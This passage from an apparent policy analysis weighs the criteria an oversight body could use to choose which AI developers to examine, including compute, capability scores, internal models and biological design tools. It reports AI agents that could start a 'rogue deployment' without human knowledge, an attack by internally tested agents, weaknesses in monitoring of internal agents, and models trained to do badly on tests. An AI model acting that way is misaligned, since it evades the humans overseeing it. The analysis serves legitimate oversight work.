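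Anthropic's first place is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* says that records labelled "speculative" may be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. Epoch AI's note on Claude Opus 4 gives a narrower likely range of 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. At the bottom of that range, Anthropic would tie with Google for third place.

Amazon's absence from the list is weak evidence that its models are small. Epoch AI searched exhaustively through the releases of seven companies that it knew had enough hardware, which included Google, Meta and OpenAI but not Amazon. It looked only briefly at other developers, unless their models did well in public rankings.

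The figures are also old, and each company's newer models did not necessarily take more compute. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, though the total for GPT-5 was probably higher once experiments are included. An official who ranked the two models by their final runs would have put GPT-5 lower.

The estimates of total computing capacity are more recent but still rough. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that developers rarely disclose which chips they have, and that the figures for Google DeepMind and Meta are the least certain because nobody outside knows how the parent companies divide their chips. The 90% ranges are 0.8 to 1.7 million for Anthropic and 0.6 to 1.6 million for Meta. If the errors are independent and roughly log-normal, there is about a one in three chance that Meta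 had more capacity than Anthropic and should have ranked third. The data don't yet include Chinese laboratories.

The capability ranking has a different weakness in that it changes quickly. In July the three best models came from three different companies and were within three points of each other, with Moonshot's Kimi K3 third. Four months later Moonshot had lost third place. Such rankings are also imprecise. Epoch AI's capability index gives DeepSeek V4 Pro a score of about 150 (range 147 to 157) and OpenAI's older GPT-5.2 Pro about 155 (range 152 to 161), so the two ranges overlap.

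The AI Office could fill many of the gaps in the table with information requests, so most of what is missing is unknown only to outsiders. With public data alone, the body can be fairly sure that OpenAI belongs among the three, and it can make a good case for Anthropic. The choice of the third developer depends on which criterion the body prefers and when it makes the assessment.

### The criteria side by side

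The next table compares the five main criteria, and type of product, by how soon the information for each exists, what that information costs, how easily a developer can manipulate it, who can check it and which harms the criterion tracks.

| Criterion | When the information exists | Cost to the oversight body | How a developer can game it | Who can verify it | Harms it tracks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
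| Training compute | Before training | Low if the developer reports it | Distillation | Cloud companies, or a regulator with access to records | New dangers from the largest models |
| Company size | After each financial year | Very low | Splitting the company, though this is easy to spot | Auditors | None directly |
| Deployment scale | Months after release | Low | Choosing a favourable way to count | A regulator, with the company's data | Small risks to each of many users |
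| Capability indicators | Once there is a model to test | High | Training a model to do badly, or limiting what testers see | Anyone for open weights, invited testers for closed models | The specific dangers in the tests |
| Track record | After something goes wrong | Low for public incidents | Not looking, or not reporting | Victims, journalists and insiders | Harms that have already happened |
| Type of product | When the developer plans or launches it | Low | Describing the product as something else | Anyone who can use it | Harms that officials already associate with that product |

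As the second and last columns show, the earlier a body can get information, the less it can usually learn from it about harm. Type of product is a partial exception, if somebody has correctly guessed which products are dangerous.

Capability indicators look like the best compromise, though a score is useful only if the test covers the relevant danger. Artificial Analysis' current index gives equal weight to knowledge work, coding, science and general tasks, according to the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka. Those categories are very useful to a company choosing a model to buy, but they don't directly measure whether a model will help someone make a weapon or encourage a teenager's delusions. An oversight body that uses the index because it is free is using it to guess how a model would do on tests nobody has run.

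### Models that stay inside the laboratory

Developers use new models internally for weeks or months before releasing them, and never release some of them. Unreleased models have no customers and no public score, and Epoch AI acknowledges in *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) that its counts omit them. Yet some of the most serious incidents have begun during internal use, including the attack on Hugging Face by agents that a company was testing internally.

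The best public evidence about one such laboratory is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's AI research. The question matters for safety because a company that automates its research could produce dangerous models faster than anyone can test them.

A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. It interviewed around fifteen employees and studied internal data on test results, computing, staff numbers and the use of AI. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. By that measure, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models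 gave 1.4 (all figures as summarised by Bot Mutiny). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

None of the usual criteria would have revealed this acceleration early. METR was confident that it did not come from faster growth in training compute, so an official who watched only compute would have noticed nothing unusual. Public test scores would eventually have shown faster progress, but only after each model came out.

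The company's published account wasn't enough either. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this was stated less firmly in the private version, which METR read. The central estimate there was just below two, and a higher figure was described as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

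The work took about 27 person-weeks. At that rate, about five people could ask the same question of all eight developers in a year, which even the AI Office could manage. Access would be harder to arrange. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help competitors. Midway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. The public therefore has little means of checking METR's conclusion, although METR is a competent outsider.

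METR had tried a broader approach earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

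An oversight body could learn from this how worried to be about the four companies together, but not which one to examine first, because METR deliberately avoided inviting comparisons between them. METR had also let each company leave the exercise silently at any point before approving what it would disclose. Those concessions made sense for a group that needs companies' goodwill, but they removed the information that triage requires.

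Without inside access, computing capacity for research may be the best indicator of who could run many agents internally. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 computing about evenly between research and serving customers. If that split still held at the end of the year, OpenAI had the equivalent of almost 900,000 H100 chips for research, nearly as many as Meta's laboratory had for everything. An oversight body would still need to find out what the agents were doing and how well the company was monitoring them. METR and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent three weeks inside OpenAI testing its monitoring and found weaknesses in the system that had watched its internal agents up to 21 July (Bot Mutiny). OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the live system, but METR hasn't verified this.

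### Biological design tools

Biological design tools are models trained on DNA or protein sequences. Scientists use them to predict how a molecule will behave or to propose new molecules. The same abilities could help someone make a virus or toxin more dangerous. These tools are usually far smaller than the models behind chatbots. When Epoch AI looked for biology models above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025, it found none.

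Training ESM3, the protein model that some experts want the Commission to designate, took only a tenth of the compute set by the EU's threshold and a hundredth of California's. The other criteria are no better at picking out developers of such models. A university group may have no revenue and only a few hundred users, all of them scientists. Standard capability tests don't cover protein design, and a new tool has no track record.

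Lowering the compute threshold for every model would cover ESM3, but it would also cover many unrelated models. Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 FLOP by May 2025, and most of them had nothing to do with biology. A lower threshold for one field is more practical. President Biden's order set one for biology, and Heim and Koessler discuss such thresholds as an option.

Even this would miss some tools. By the usual formula, a model with one billion parameters and 500 billion units of training data takes 3 × 10^21 FLOP to train, about a thirtieth of Biden's lower threshold. Its danger may depend less on its size than on whether it was trained on data on viruses that infect people. An oversight body could therefore start by checking what each tool is for and what its developer trained it on, then ask biologists to test the few that look worrying. Those tests need specialists and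 perhaps a laboratory, and publishing detailed results could help an attacker.

The eight developers also illustrate how an oversight body can exclude a developer before applying any criterion. A body that draws its candidates from news about chatbots would list Google and OpenAI but not a small protein-design group, without noticing that it had already used a filter.

### Combining criteria

Most published schemes use more than one criterion, and it matters a great deal whether a developer must meet all of them or any one.

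In the invented year, five of the 40 models need a deep evaluation. Suppose two criteria each select 80% of these dangerous models and 20% of the others, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule | Dangerous models selected, on average | Low-risk models selected, on average |
|---|---|---|
| One criterion alone | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| A model must meet both | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| A model must meet either | 4.8 | 12.6 |

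Requiring both criteria nearly eliminates wasted cases but misses more dangerous models, whereas accepting either one catches more of those models and wastes more cases. In practice, the gain from a second criterion would be smaller because the two criteria's mistakes aren't independent. Compute and revenue criteria, for instance, both tend to exclude small companies, so a small company missed under one will probably be missed under the other.

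California applies its full set of duties only to developers that meet both a compute and a revenue criterion, while the EU accepts either compute or designation. Heim and Koessler propose using compute first and capability tests second, and the UK institute uses three tiers of increasingly thorough tests. METR instead proposes that outsiders assess every leading developer's internal use of AI at regular intervals, regardless of what the company has just released.

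Heim and Koessler's sequence is the easiest to apply to the eight developers. The first step below uses the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The second step uses Artificial Analysis' scores in place of real tests for dangerous capabilities, with the November ranking where there is one.

| Developer | Step 1: a model above 10^25 FLOP? | Step 2: capability | Gets a place? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | First in November | Yes |
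| OpenAI | Yes | Second in November | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Third in November | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | 51 in July | No |
| Moonshot | Unknown | 57 in July | No, but third in July |
| DeepSeek | Unknown for its latest models | 53 in August | No |
| Amazon | Unknown | No score | Impossible to say |
| Character.AI | Probably not | Not tested | No |

Adding the compute step gives the same result as using capability alone. It removes only Character.AI, which wouldn't have done well in the second step anyway. The compute step could also do harm, depending on how the body treats the three unknowns. DeepSeek V4 Pro's compute, for example, can't be worked out from its 1.7 trillion parameters, because many of them may be inactive, as in V3. If the body had applied the sequence in July and dropped every developer without proof of a large training run, it would have excluded Moonshot, which then had the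 third-best model in the world.

Compute is a more useful first step when a body has thousands of models to sort. With eight developers it saves one test.

Real tests in the second step would also use some of the body's capacity. If ten short tests take as much work as one deep evaluation, testing the seven remaining developers would take as much work as 0.7 of a deep evaluation, and the body could complete only two of its three deep evaluations. If it tested only Amazon, Moonshot and DeepSeek and relied on public scores for the other four, the tests would take 0.3 of an evaluation, and the third evaluation would still have to be shallower.

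No version of the sequence can select Character.AI, because neither step concerns the harm it may have done. The body could fill two places through the sequence and keep the third for a developer that the sequence misses. Google would then lose its place. If the body's remit includes harm to children, Character.AI would be the obvious replacement. It has a troubling record, and a new owner is about to take over the service. If the remit is hacking, the place should probably go to Moonshot, because it plans to release model weights and nobody can undo a release.
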